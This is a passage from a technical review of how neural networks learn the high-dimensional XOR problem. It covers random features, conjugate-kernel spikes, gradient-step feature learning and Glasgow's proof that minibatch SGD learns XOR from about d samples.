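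Too few samples have the same effect as too few features, so the smaller of n and N replaces N in the formula. With unlimited width, a kernel needs about d²/r⁴ samples. The plane of the centres can be estimated from the covariance of 4d/r⁴ unlabelled samples from the mixture, which is fewer by a factor of about d/4. At d = 1,000 and r² = 10, the kernel needs roughly 10,000 samples and estimating the plane takes roughly 40.

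Refinetti and colleagues did not attempt rigorous proofs. Their formula for random features assumes many more samples than features, and for smaller samples they rely on earlier work, including that of Ghorbani and colleagues. Their equations for the trained network start from weights that already overlap with the centres, which leaves out the initial escape from the saddle. The trained network can also need a large multiple of d samples. In one run with eight hidden units and d = 1,000, the weights were best aligned with the centres after about 300 samples per dimension, then drifted slightly away because perfect alignment does not minimise the squared error. Using more than four hidden units made runs succeed more often but did not lower the final error.

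### A nonlinear layer that acts like a linear one

Random matrix theory gives a more detailed account of the same failure. Shift and scale the activation σ so that σ(ξ) has mean 0 and variance 1 when ξ is a standard Gaussian variable. Its first two *Hermite coefficients* are

b = E[ξ σ(ξ)] and c = E[(ξ² − 1) σ(ξ)].

The coefficient b measures how strongly the activation's output follows its input, and c measures how strongly the output follows the square of its input. For smooth activations, b is also the average slope and c is the average second derivative. The linear part of the output contributes b² to its variance, and the quadratic part contributes c²/2.

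| Activation, after centring and scaling | b | c | Linear share | Quadratic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 0.96 | 0 | 93% | 0% |
| ReLU | 0.86 | 0.68 | 73% | 23% |
| GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) | 0.85 | 0.72 | 72% | 26% |
| √(x² + 1) − 1 | 0 | 1.39 | 0% | 97% |

The *linear equivalent* replaces the hidden layer's output on Gaussian noise by

σ(w·z) ≈ b (w·z) + √(1 − b²) · (independent noise).

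For ReLU, the replacement turns 27% of the variance into noise, and most of that 27% is the quadratic part, which XOR requires.

The replacement works because inner products between different data points are small. If every point has length about 1, then xᵢ·xⱼ is typically of size 1/√d and its square of size 1/d. A random n by n matrix with entries of size 1/√d has eigenvalues of order √(n/d), which stay of constant order when n is proportional to d. If the entries instead fluctuate by about 1/d, the eigenvalues are of order √n/d and vanish as d grows. So apart from a constant shift of its entries, the quadratic part of the kernel contributes only its diagonal, as independent noise would.

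Hu and Lu (2020) proved in *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features* that replacing a random-features model with a linear Gaussian model of matching covariance preserves the limiting training and test errors, as well as the eigenvalues. For Gaussian XOR, a readout on that linear model therefore has no signal to learn from.

*When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this equivalence breaks down when the number of samples n and the number of features N grow like d², if the target depends on only a few directions and either the training loss or the test loss is not the squared error. The paper compares two targets for which the Gaussian model predicts identical errors, one depending on a single direction and the other a polynomial with random coefficients. In simulations with d = 50 and 1,250 samples, the prediction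 was right for the random polynomial, but for the single-direction target it was right only when both losses were squared errors. With that target, the fitted predictor contains a squared Gaussian component that a purely Gaussian model omits.

### The spikes of the conjugate kernel

Cranston and colleagues prove what the linear equivalent implies for the XOR mixture when n, d and N grow in proportion and r² stays fixed. They assume random Gaussian weights and a smooth activation, and they describe the whole spectrum of the conjugate kernel.

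The bulk takes its shape from the noise alone. With infinitely many hidden units, it would be the Marchenko–Pastur band of the data's inner products, shrunk by the factor b² and shifted up by 1 − b². A finite width spreads it further. Three kinds of structure could add spikes to this bulk. The table lists the size of the term that each contributes to the kernel before noise, and its value for a ReLU layer with n = 5,000, N = d = 15,000 and r² = 36:

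| Structure | Size of the term | Value | Pattern across data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengths and average overlaps of the points | c²n/(2d) | 0.08 | Constant, or varying with each point's length |
| Clusters, through b | b²r²n/(2d) | 4.4 | Positive at μ and negative at −μ, likewise for ±ν |
| Labels, through c | c²r⁴n/(4d²) | 0.003 | Positive for one class and negative for the other |

The terms in the top row are present even in pure noise. Squared inner products are never negative, so on average they add c²/(2d) to every off-diagonal entry of the kernel. A constant matrix with these entries has the eigenvalue c²n/(2d). A hidden layer's average output also depends slightly on the data point's length, which produces another term of equal size. When these terms are large enough, they produce two *uninformative spikes* at the same location. The spikes cannot appear if c²/2 ≤ b², so tanh,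 ReLU and GELU never produce them at fixed r².

Benigni and Péché (2022), in *Largest Eigenvalues of the Conjugate Kernel of Single-Layered Neural Networks*, had already found that the position of such spikes depends on the distributions of the weights and the data and on the layer's dimensions. Cranston and colleagues reproduced the spikes on pure noise with n = 6,000 and N = d = 1,000, using cosine activations for which b = 0. With b = 0, spikes appear only if the term exceeds √(n/N), which is about 2.45 here. The term equals 1.8 for the activation based on cos(2x), which gave no spikes, and 4.0 for the one based on cos(1.5x), which gave two.

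The clusters produce two *linear spikes* if b is nonzero and the signal is strong enough. The spikes' eigenvectors have the same pattern as those of the matrix of raw inner products xᵢ·xⱼ, so they locate the clusters but are uncorrelated with the labels.

When n grows only in proportion to d, the label pattern itself never produces a spike, because its term has d² in the denominator and vanishes. Cranston and colleagues prove that the share of the label vector's squared length in the span of the spike eigenvectors tends to zero. The label term becomes comparable to the noise when n is about d²/r⁴, the scale that Refinetti and colleagues found from classification errors.

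The simulation used the ReLU example in the table. ReLU is not smooth enough for the theorem, but the spectrum still matched the prediction, with two eigenvalues outside the bulk and no uninformative spikes. Plotting each data point by its entries in the two spike eigenvectors gave four separate clouds in the XOR arrangement, so no straight line can separate the two classes. Overlap between the clusters cannot explain this failure, because the oracle makes almost no errors at this SNR.

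The theorem covers only the spikes, but a linear readout can also use the bulk. This simulation has three times as many hidden units as samples, so some readout could fit any set of training labels exactly. The conclusion that such a fit does not generalize to new points comes from separate error analyses of kernels and random features.

### Clustering by distance

Spectral clustering starts from a matrix of similarities f(‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²), where f is a function such as exp(−t/2), and groups the points using the leading eigenvectors of a normalised version of that matrix. Cranston and colleagues apply a general theorem of Couillet and Benaych-Georges to show that this method also misses the XOR labels. The matrix has two isolated eigenvalues when r² exceeds the same threshold as for the covariance spikes, about 3.5 in the setting of the simulation. Their eigenvectors reveal the clusters, but the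 overlap of these eigenvectors with the labels again tends to zero.

The distances between the centres show why. With noise variance 1/d, the squared distance between two random points is about 2, plus a contribution from their centres:

- 0 if they come from the same cluster,
- 4r²/d if they come from opposite clusters, which share a label,
- 2r²/d if they have different labels.

Two points with the same label are equally likely to come from the same cluster or from opposite ones, so their average contribution to the squared distance is 2r²/d, the same as for points with different labels. With r² = 36 and d = 15,000, each contribution is at most 0.0096, while noise gives the squared distance a standard deviation of about 0.023. Over such a narrow range, f is nearly linear, so the average similarity is almost the same within a class as between classes. The curvature of f makes these averages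 differ only by an amount of order r⁴/d².

### Recovering the labels from the spikes

Cranston and colleagues point out that a further nonlinear transformation of the linear spikes could recover the labels, so the conjugate kernel has not lost the information. In the two coordinates given by the spike eigenvectors, the problem is a two-dimensional XOR with four clusters of points. A classifier that uses the squares and the product of these coordinates has three quadratic features to fit, compared with 112,507,500 for the original 15,000 inputs. One could also group the points into the four clusters and check a few labels in each. The failure is therefore specific to methods that apply a linear readout directly to the fixed features.

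This shortcut relies on the mixture's extra variance in the plane of the centres, so it doesn't work for isotropic inputs. Ghorbani and colleagues note that random features would work much better if their weights lay in the subspace the target depends on. For isotropic XOR, only the labels identify that subspace, so the labels have to influence the hidden weights.

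## What do the first gradient steps add to the hidden layer?

A single gradient step makes the hidden weights depend on the labels. When the network is about as wide as the input dimension d, the step adds nearly the same direction to every hidden unit. For XOR, this shared direction is noise. The useful directions differ from unit to unit and stand out only when the batch has about d² samples.

### One step, one direction

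Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, analysed a simplified training procedure that much later work has adopted. They kept the output weights a at small random values, took one gradient step on the hidden weights, and then fitted new output weights on fresh data by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights). The inputs were isotropic Gaussian vectors, and n, d and N grew in proportion.

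Collect the hidden weights in a matrix with one row per unit. Ba and colleagues prove that a step of size η changes this matrix by approximately

η b a β̂ᵀ, with β̂ = (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ,

where b is the activation's first Hermite coefficient. Every row of this matrix is a multiple of β̂, so the matrix has rank one. All units move along the same line, each by an amount proportional to its output weight. The weight matrix then consists of a bulk from the random initialisation and at most one new spike. The gradient also contains the term that XOR needs, the label-weighted covariance M times each unit's own weights. But that term points in a different direction for each unit, so the pieces do not add up to a spike.

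The vector β̂ estimates E[yx]. If E[yx] has length m and the labels have mean square 1, β̂ has squared length m² + d/n, where d/n is sampling noise. The spike has strength θ = bη√(m² + d/n) and leaves the bulk when θ exceeds (N/d)^(1/4). Ba and colleagues show that the squared alignment of its singular vector with E[yx] then tends to

m²/(m² + d/n) · [1 − (N/d + θ²)/(θ²(θ² + 1))].

The first factor is the share of β̂ that is signal. The second accounts for the random initial weights. For n = 4d, N = d and bη = 4, the formulas give:

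| Target | m² | Largest singular value (bulk edge at 2) | Squared alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the variance is linear | 0.5 | 3.75 | 0.61 |
| XOR | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |

XOR also produces a spike, but the spike is uninformative. Its direction is a sum of input vectors multiplied by signs that are uncorrelated with them, and only about 2/d of its squared length lies in the relevant plane, as for any random direction. The theorem assumes a target with bounded slope, such as the output of the four-unit network in the first section, but the same calculation of β̂ applies to the product and its sign.

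This spike can look informative on the samples used for the step, because xᵢ·β̂ includes the term yᵢ‖xᵢ‖²/n, which is about (d/n)yᵢ and so carries the point's own label. With n = 4d, the XOR labels account for 20% of the variance of xᵢ·β̂ on the training points and none on new points. A spike that aligns with training labels is therefore not evidence that the network has found the XOR plane.

### What a readout can do with the spike

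How much the first gradient steps help the readout depends on the step size η. When η stays fixed as the network grows, Ba and colleagues prove that the hidden layer still behaves like a linear layer with added noise after any fixed number of steps, so ridge regression on its outputs cannot beat the best linear function of the input. The proof covers odd activations, and targets that depend on one direction and have a linear part. When η grows like √N, one step changes each unit's weights by as much as their initial size, and the readout can fit nonlinear functions of β̂·x. For example, if the activation and the target are both the error function, the error after that step is at most of order d/n.

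Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step*, studied the range in between, with η growing like N^α for α between 0 and ½. As α passes 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and so on, more spikes appear in the matrix of hidden-layer outputs, each carrying another polynomial feature. They prove that these spikes determine the limiting training and test errors. The weights still have only the one spike along β̂, so the new spikes in the outputs do not correspond to new input directions.

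For the largest steps, *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step* (Cui, Pesce and colleagues, 2024) derives exact error formulas by replacing the trained layer with *spiked random features*, which are random weights (the bulk) plus a rank-one term (the spike). The rest of the gradient acts as noise that rescales the initial weights. Three numbers describe the layer: the strength of the spike, the scale of the bulk, and the cosine between the spike and the target's direction. For XOR, the cosine between the spike and every direction in the target's plane tends to zero, which leaves random features with a random spike.

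In *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time*, Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues (2023) isolated the XOR part of a target by comparing two targets in 256 dimensions, with batches of 4, 8 and 16 samples per dimension. For z₁ + z₁z₂, one gradient step found only z₁, but the readout fitted the product as well, because the target is linear in z₂ once z₁ is available. For z₁ + z₂z₃, whose XOR-type term z₂z₃ does not involve z₁, the step again found z₁, and the network did no better than random features.

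With clustered inputs, the first gradient step still learns only one direction from the labels. In *Asymptotic Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks after One Gradient Step*, Demir and Doğan (2025) consider mixtures of Gaussian clusters, each with a few directions of larger variance. They prove that a network after one step has the same training and test errors as a model with a polynomial activation. The polynomial's degree depends on the step size multiplied by the largest variance in the data, so widely spread data can partly make up for a small step. The main theorem assumes that every cluster is centred at the origin, which excludes the XOR mixture, although they discuss how to relax this assumption. Allowing other centres would not by itself help with XOR, because the step would still learn a single direction from the labels, and the average of yx is zero on the XOR mixture.

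### A batch of order d²

The useful term in each unit's gradient is present at any batch size, but small batches bury it in noise. A rough calculation for a ReLU unit and random-sign inputs shows how much data it takes to uncover it. Leaving out the output weight, the average gradient within the plane has squared length of about 1/(πd), by the formula for M w in the second section. Sampling noise contributes about d/(2n), because the unit is active on half of the points and each input has squared length d. The two are equal at n = πd²/2, or about 1.6 million samples when d = 1,000:

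| Batch size, d = 1,000 | Share of one unit's squared gradient in the XOR plane |
|---|---|
| 4,000 (4d) | 0.5% |
| 100,000 (100d) | 6% |
| 1,000,000 (d²) | 39% |
| 10,000,000 (10d²) | 86% |

Dandi and colleagues prove the corresponding scaling for Gaussian inputs. If the target's information exponent is 2 and the batch is smaller than d² by some power of d, the share of each unit's weights that lies in the relevant subspace after one step tends to zero as d grows. With a batch of order d² and a suitably large step, each unit's share does not shrink with d, and together the units span all directions visible in the second-order statistics, which for XOR is the whole plane. The activation must have a nonzero second Hermite coefficient, which ReLU has and tanh lacks.

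The units also no longer all move along the same line. In a simulation with d = 512, d² samples (262,144) and a target that was a sum of quadratic functions of two directions, the gradients of 40 units pointed in many directions within the plane spanned by those two. When the target had a linear part, the gradients all lay on a single line, however large the batch.

Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi had already proved the positive half of this result for polynomials, with a complete training procedure. They set the weight decay (a term that shrinks the weights at each step) to cancel the initial weights exactly, so the new weights are a multiple of the gradient alone. They then draw random offsets for the hidden units and train only the output weights. For a polynomial of degree p in r hidden directions, the procedure needs about d²r + drᵖ samples, whereas kernels need about dᵖ.

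The product x₁x₂ has degree 2, so one large gradient step and a fixed kernel both need on the order of d² samples to learn it. The network has an advantage when the target has a higher degree or when the network reuses what it has learned. Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi show that once the hidden weights lie in the right plane, the network can learn another polynomial of the same two features from a number of samples that does not depend on d, whereas a kernel would have to learn it from scratch. Dandi and colleagues point out that different machines can process the samples in a single large batch at the same time. SGD with one sample per step needs fewer samples in total but has to process them in sequence.

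Splitting the data into several smaller batches does not make XOR learnable if the number of steps stays fixed. Dandi and colleagues analyse repeated steps on fresh batches of order d. At each step, the network learns the directions in which the target has a linear part, given the directions it has already learned. The target z₁ + z₂ + z₁² − z₂² takes two steps. The network learns z₁ + z₂ in the first. The rest of the target is (z₁ + z₂)(z₁ − z₂), which is linear in z₁ − z₂ once z₁ + z₂ is known, so the network can learn z₁ − z₂ in the second. Without the linear part z₁ + z₂, the target is just an XOR-type product. The network then learns no direction in the first step, so it has none to use in the second, and the same holds for every later step. The theorem covers polynomial targets and activations, so it applies to the product form of XOR.

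### Does a second step reach XOR?

Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, show that when a network's width grows in proportion to n and d, a second gradient step on the same data can find directions that fresh data would miss. They take two steps of sizes N^α₁ and N^α₂, with both exponents at least 0 and below ½, and work out every spike in the resulting weight matrix.

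After the first step, all units share a component along β̂, and the gradient at the second step depends on powers of β̂·x. It contains the directions

β̂_q = (1/n) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·β̂)^q xᵢ, for q = 0, 1, 2, …

The sum runs over the second batch. The term with q = 0 is the plain average of yx again. The term with index q adds a contribution of order N^(α₂ − q(½ − α₁)) to the weights, so it remains in the limit only if α₂ is at least q(½ − α₁). The number of new directions is therefore the whole-number part of α₂/(½ − α₁), up to a maximum set by the degree of the activation. If α₁ + α₂ < ½, there are no new directions, and two steps on the same batch are equivalent to one step of their combined size.

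With α₁ = 0.3 and α₂ = 0.4, the formula allows two new directions, for q = 1 and q = 2. Moniri and Hassani tested this case with 40,000 samples in 14,000 dimensions, 20,000 tanh units and the cubic target z³ − 3z. The weight matrix had one outlier after the first step and two after the second. The q = 1 direction did not appear. This fits the theory, because that direction's coefficient has tanh's second Hermite coefficient, which is zero, as a factor.

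The cubic target has information exponent 3 and no linear part, so the first step does not find the target's direction. The second step can find it if it reuses the first batch. In that case xᵢ·β̂ contains (d/n)yᵢ, as above, and the sum for q = 2 contains (d/n)² times the average of y³x. The target is uncorrelated with z but its cube is not, so this average points along the hidden direction. If the second batch is fresh, xᵢ·β̂ has no yᵢ term, and Moniri and Hassani prove that the overlap tends to zero for every q. In the simulation, the second singular vector aligned with the hidden direction only when the batch was reused.

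XOR gains nothing from reuse. Its product form is (u² − v²)/2, where u and v are the coordinates along the two axes of the XOR plane, so it fits the theorem's assumptions. For such a target, the overlap of β̂_q with the u direction tends to

E[u y ((d/n) y + G)^q],

where G is independent Gaussian noise. Changing the sign of u leaves y and G as they were but reverses the sign of the whole expression, so the average is zero for every q, and likewise for v. The second step thus misses XOR with fresh and reused batches alike, for all step sizes that the theorem allows. Powers of the label help with the cubic target because it is an odd function of z. XOR is even in both u and v, and so is every power of it. This agrees with Montanari and Wang's result that a fixed number of full-batch steps leaves the hard subspace undiscovered.

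The second step acts on the XOR plane, but too weakly to matter yet. For q = 1, β̂₁ is the sample version of M applied to β̂. The component of β̂ in the plane is about 1/√n in size, and M multiplies it by a constant, so it stays close to zero.

### A spike placed in the weights by hand

Cranston and colleagues study a hidden layer that contains a useful direction. They add a rank-one term θabᵀ to random hidden weights, where a is a random vector of length about 1, b is the vector of all ones, and θ grows like N^(1/4). They compute the conjugate kernel on independent data from the XOR mixture, with n, d and N in proportion and a fixed SNR r². With the added term and strong enough parameters, a spike of this kernel aligns with the labels, whereas none does without the term, as the previous section described.

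The mechanism depends on the number s = b·x, which the added term feeds into every unit. In this version of the mixture, one class has its two centres along b and the other has them along a vector orthogonal to b. In the first class, s is +r or −r plus noise of variance 1, and in the second it is noise alone. The average of s is zero in both classes, but s² averages 1 + r² in the first and 1 in the second, so the average of s² distinguishes them. The hidden layer's output depends on s² because the activation is curved, and the activation's second Hermite coefficient c measures this curvature.

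The term with s² contributes to the kernel with a size of

¾ c² θ⁴ (n/N²) (3 + 3r² + r⁴/2).

Cranston and colleagues simulated a ReLU layer with n = N = 8,000, d = 4,000, r² = 36 and θ = 5. For these values the expression is about 21, while the label term of a purely random layer would be about 0.08. Apart from its mean, s² shares 81% of its variance with the labels. The kernel also has a much larger eigenvalue, whose eigenvector follows s itself and is uncorrelated with the labels. After they projected this direction out, two eigenvalues stood outside the bulk, and the eigenvector of the second separated the two classes. With tanh, c is zero and no label-aligned spike appears at any θ in the theorem's range.

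This result does not explain how training finds the XOR directions, because the construction supplies one of them from the start. The all-ones vector is parallel to one pair of cluster centres. If b instead had a cosine ρ with that axis and were orthogonal to the other, the difference between the classes would contain ρ²r² in place of r². For a random direction in 4,000 dimensions, ρ² is about 1/4,000, which reduces the difference in the average of s² from 36 to 0.009.

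Even if b lies in the right plane, s² may not distinguish the classes. If b is halfway between the two axes, s is ±r/√2 plus noise in all four clusters, so s² has the same distribution in both classes. This halfway direction is one of the two original XOR coordinates.

Cranston and colleagues motivate the rank-one form partly by the one-step results of Ba and colleagues, in which the spike is informative only if the target has a linear part. One step on XOR data with n proportional to d would give β̂ in place of b, and β̂ is close to a random direction.

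### First-layer weights trained on images

Cranston and colleagues also tried weights from actual training on a different task. They trained a fully connected network with 20 layers of 512 units on CIFAR-2, a two-class set of small colour images, each with 3,072 input values. After 50 steps of SGD with 128 images per step, the network classified 80.4% of the test images correctly. They then applied its first-layer weights to 8,000 points from an XOR mixture with r² = 36 and computed the conjugate kernel with a ReLU activation.

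During these 50 steps, spikes emerged in the spectrum of the first-layer weights. At step 50, the kernel on the XOR data had four spikes. Its fourth eigenvector, which had been pure noise early in training, aligned almost perfectly with the XOR labels, even though the network had never been trained on XOR data. Cranston and colleagues suggest that spikes acquired in ordinary training can make quadratic features visible, and they present their theorem as an idealised model of this effect.

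The choice of coordinates offers a simpler explanation, though this is an inference. The XOR data in this test have the same centres as in the theorem, so one of the two axes is again the all-ones vector, whose inner product with an image is the image's overall brightness. Brightness varies a great deal between photographs, and a first layer trained on them could easily develop a large component along this axis. That component would act like the planted b, so the theorem would suggest a label-aligned spike regardless of what else the network had learned about images. One way to test this explanation is to rotate the XOR data into a random plane before applying the trained weights, which should make the alignment disappear if brightness is responsible.

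## How does stochastic gradient descent learn XOR from about d samples?

A fixed number of gradient steps on batches of order d is not enough to find the XOR directions, so the number of steps has to grow with d, though it can grow slowly. Glasgow proved in 2023 that ordinary minibatch SGD learns isotropic XOR from d · polylog(d) samples, whereas kernel methods need about d².

### The theorem

Each input x is a vector of random signs, and its label is y = −x₁x₂. The network has N ReLU units without bias terms and computes f(x) = (1/N) Σ aₖ ReLU(wₖ·x). Each weight vector wₖ starts at a random point on a sphere of radius θ, and each output weight aₖ starts at θ or −θ with equal probability. The training loss is 2 log(1 + exp(−y f(x))). Each SGD step uses a batch of B fresh samples and updates both layers simultaneously with step size η. Glasgow multiplies each unit's gradient by N to cancel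 the factor 1/N in the output.

The version that Glasgow published in 2024 states that there is a constant C for which the following conditions suffice when d is large enough:

- the initial scale θ is 1/(log d)^C,
- the batch size B is at least d/θ,
- the width N is between 1/θ and d^C,
- the step size η is between d^(−C) and θ.

At some step no later than C log(d)/η, the expected loss on new data is at most a negative power of log d. The probability of failure shrinks faster than any power of 1/d. With the smallest batch and the largest step size, the total number of samples is at most C d (log d)^(2C+1). A misclassified point has a loss of at least 2 log 2, or about 1.39, so the classification error vanishes as the expected loss does.

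The proof uses powers of log d with exponents in the hundreds, and at d = 10,000 even the fifth power exceeds d. The theorem therefore shows how the number of samples needed scales with d, but it doesn't give a useful sample count for a network of practical size.

### How the signal grows

Glasgow splits each unit's weights into three parts. For a unit with a positive output weight, the *signal* part is the component along e₁ − e₂ and the *opposing* part is the component along e₁ + e₂. For a unit with a negative output weight, the two directions swap. The *orthogonal* part contains the other d − 2 coordinates. In the first phase of training, the slope of the loss is still close to −y on every point, so the units evolve almost independently.

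To find how fast the signal grows, we consider a unit with a > 0 whose signal part has length s. Points with y = −1 have no component along e₁ − e₂, so only points with y = +1 can move the unit in that direction. As in the second section, we pair these points so that the two in each pair have the same irrelevant coordinates, while x₁ and x₂ both have opposite signs. The irrelevant coordinates add the same amount h to the unit's input on both points, while the signal part adds √2 s on one and subtracts it on the other.

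A pair contributes only if the signal decides whether the unit is active, which means |h| < √2 s. The unit is then active only on the point that lies on its own side, and this point pushes the signal further out. Half of the data have y = +1, half of those lie on the unit's side, and each has a component of √2 in the signal direction. Measuring time t as the number of steps multiplied by η, this gives

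ds/dt = (√2/4) |a| · P(|h| < √2 s).

Since h is a sum of many small random terms, it is approximately Gaussian with standard deviation ‖w‖. For small s, the probability is therefore about 2s/(√π ‖w‖), and

ds/dt ≈ (1/√(2π)) · (|a|/‖w‖) · s.

If |a| = ‖w‖, the growth rate is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. The initialisation sets |a| and ‖w‖ equal, and training keeps them nearly equal. Scaling w by a positive factor changes a ReLU unit's output exactly as scaling a by the same factor does, so a² and ‖w‖² change by equal amounts in the limit of small steps.

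The opposing part shrinks at the same rate, because the points along that axis have the other label. The orthogonal part hardly changes, because the two classes' contributions to the gradient nearly cancel in each coordinate.

For d = 10,000, the signal of a typical unit starts at about 1/√d = 1/100 of the unit's length. Growing by a factor of 100 takes a time of ln(100)/0.4, or about 12:

| Time | Signal length relative to the orthogonal part | Share of pairs with y = +1 in which the signal decides |
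|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03 | 4% |
| 6 | 0.11 | 12% |
| 9 | 0.36 | 39% |
| 11.5 | 1 | 84% |

With a step size of 0.01, this is about 1,150 steps. Increasing d to one million only raises the time to about 17, because the time is proportional to log d. Once the signal is much longer than the orthogonal part, the signal determines the outcome for almost every pair, the probability approaches 1, and ds/dt approaches 0.35 |a|.

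Glasgow points out that some earlier methods don't cover this logarithmic time. Limit theorems that replace high-dimensional SGD with a low-dimensional process, and mean-field approximations for very wide networks, hold only for a time that stays bounded as d grows. Applied directly to XOR, they stop being valid before the units leave the saddle.

### Two corrections to the simple picture

The growth law assumes a slope of exactly −y, which holds only when the network's output is zero. The output is actually small but nonzero, which can cause an error of order θ²|a| in a unit's gradient. Because θ shrinks only like a power of log d, an error of this size is much larger than the signal's contribution to the gradient, which starts at about 0.4|a|/√d.

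The pairing of data points solves this problem too. Two paired points differ only in x₁ and x₂, which barely affect the network's output at this stage, so the slope of the loss has almost the same error on both. If the unit is active on both points, the errors cancel within the relevant plane. Most of the remaining error comes from the pairs in which x₁ and x₂ decide whether the unit is active, and the same pairs produce the signal. The error therefore shrinks along with the signal and stays below it for a substantial fraction of the units. Glasgow calls this the most important lemma of the first phase.

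A second correction is needed because h is a sum of random signs and only approximately Gaussian. At the start, the signal decides a pair with probability of order 1/√d, and the error of the Gaussian approximation can be just as large. Glasgow therefore first proves a much smaller but still constant growth rate. At this rate, the signal grows large enough within a bounded time for the approximation to become accurate.

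At the end of this phase, at least a tenth of the units point towards each of the four cluster centres, and the signal component of those units' weights is longer than their other components by a factor that is a power of log d.

### Why the batches contain more than d samples

A batch gives only an estimate of the expected gradient. Along the signal direction, the push on a typical unit starts at 0.4|a|/√d, while the sampling noise has a standard deviation of about 0.71|a|/√B, because the unit is active on half of the points. For d = 10,000:

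| Batch size B | Noise in one step, relative to the push |
|---|---|
| 100 | 18 |
| 10,000 (d) | 1.8 |
| 31,400 (πd) | 1 |
| 1,000,000 (100d) | 0.18 |

Glasgow's proof bounds the noise separately at each step and for all units at once, which adds a factor of log d to the bound. The push exceeds this bound only if the batch size B is larger than d by a factor of some power of log d. With much smaller batches, noise within the bound could cancel the push at every step, so the proof could not guarantee any growth.

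A single large step needs about d² samples because the new weights keep the gradient's noise in all d directions. With many small steps, the signal compounds, but training does not amplify the noise in the irrelevant directions, which changes from step to step. Only the noise along the signal direction competes with the signal.

The proof also does not use the fact that noise from different steps partly cancels. Over one unit of time, the accumulated noise from 1/η steps along the signal direction is about 0.71|a|√(η/B). For fixed a, this depends only on B/η, the number of samples per unit of time, so small batches with small steps could in principle work as well as large batches. Glasgow leaves a batch size of 1 as an open question. One possible approach is to bound the accumulated noise directly, as Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath did for a single hidden direction.

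### How joint training preserves the lead

Once the signals are large, the network's output affects the slope of the loss and the units no longer evolve independently. Glasgow analyses this second phase by ignoring the irrelevant coordinates when computing the slope. The slope at each of the four centres then depends on the *margin* γ, which is the network's output there multiplied by the correct label. Its size is g = 2/(1 + exp(γ)), which is 1 at a margin of zero and falls towards zero as the margin grows.

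Consider a unit whose signal dominates and points towards one centre. It is active on almost every point of that cluster and almost no point of the opposite one. Its signal and its output weight then grow according to

ds/dt ≈ 0.35 g |a| and d|a|/dt ≈ 0.35 g s.

Each grows at a rate proportional to the other, so both grow exponentially. Their product, which determines how much the unit adds to the margin, grows at a rate of about 0.71 g.

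The unit's opposing and orthogonal parts matter mainly on inputs from the opposite class. The signal contributes nothing on those inputs, so the other two parts determine when the unit is active, and any output it produces has the wrong sign. Gradient descent shrinks whichever part causes most of this activity. Glasgow shows that a weighted sum of the two parts' squared lengths decreases whenever it is so large that the signal might no longer dominate.

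Many units still have no dominant signal at this point, and the exponential growth keeps them unimportant. Suppose one unit has a signal of length 10 and another has only noise, of length 0.1. If joint training multiplies both by the same factor, the first remains 100 times as long as the second. If the output weights were fixed at 1, each unit would grow by adding length at a bounded rate. Adding 10 to both would give 20 and 10.1, so the first would be only about twice as long.

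Glasgow proves that units without a dominant signal grow no faster than the useful units of the weakest cluster, up to a small correction. If the output weights were fixed, this argument would not show that the share of units without a dominant signal stays negligible. The proof therefore leaves open whether training only the first layer would fail. Glasgow notes that tight control over the balance between the clusters might also keep that share negligible.

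The loss partly balances the clusters because its slope is larger where the margin is smaller. If one centre has a margin of 0.5 and another a margin of 3, the slopes are 0.76 and 0.09, and the margins grow at rates of about 0.53 and 0.07. The weaker cluster catches up, and eventually all four margins become large. In Glasgow's outline, this phase lasts for a time of order log log d, so finding the signal takes almost all of the training time.

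### In what sense order d is near-optimal

SGD with randomly oriented initial weights is *rotation-invariant*, meaning that rotating all training and test inputs in the same way does not change the distribution of its predictions. Glasgow proves that every such algorithm needs almost d samples. If the two relevant coordinates are chosen at random and the number of samples n is at most d/(log d)², the algorithm misclassifies new points with probability at least 3%.

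The proof works by counting the test points that a rotation-invariant algorithm cannot distinguish. If two test points have the same inner products with all training inputs, some rotation moves one to the other and leaves the training inputs unchanged, so the algorithm's answers for both points must have the same distribution. With d = 10,000 and n = 100 training inputs, each inner product has at most 10,001 possible values, so there are at most 10,001¹⁰⁰, or about 2¹³²⁹, groups of indistinguishable points. The input space contains 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ points, so an average group has at least 2⁸⁶⁷¹. Glasgow shows that in groups this large, any fixed answer is wrong on at least 15% of the points for at least a quarter of the possible coordinate pairs.

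The lower bound of about d samples applies to algorithms that have no information about which directions are special. Algorithms that use the original coordinates can learn XOR from far fewer. For d = 10,000 there are about 50 million coordinate pairs, and each random sample rules out any given wrong pair with probability ½. After 40 samples, the expected number of wrong pairs that still fit all the labels is about 0.00005, so an exhaustive search would almost certainly find the right one.

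According to Glasgow, several earlier results reached about d samples, but with a different network or algorithm. Yu Bai and Jason Lee (2019) and Minshuo Chen and colleagues (2020) changed both the architecture and the training so that the network behaved like the second-order term of its expansion around the initial weights. Emmanuel Abbe, Enric Boix-Adserà and Theodor Misiakiewicz (2023) trained the layers one after the other, with an algorithm that uses the original coordinates and is therefore not rotation-invariant. Wei and colleagues' bound is for a global minimum that Glasgow describes as computationally intractable to find.

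Sitan Chen and Raghu Meka (2020) had already found a polynomial-time algorithm for Gaussian inputs that learns polynomials of a few hidden directions from about d samples. Glasgow showed that standard training of a standard network can learn XOR from about d samples too.

### Gaussian inputs, where points lie on the boundary

With random signs, every point has |x₁| = |x₂| = 1, so it lies at distance 1 from the lines where the label changes. When the inputs are Gaussian and y = −sign(x₁x₂), some points lie arbitrarily close to these lines, so there is no margin between the classes. Glasgow expected the first phase of the analysis to extend to Gaussian inputs but knew no direct way to extend the second. If the margins at the four centres became very unequal, a unit's signal could grow in the wrong direction.

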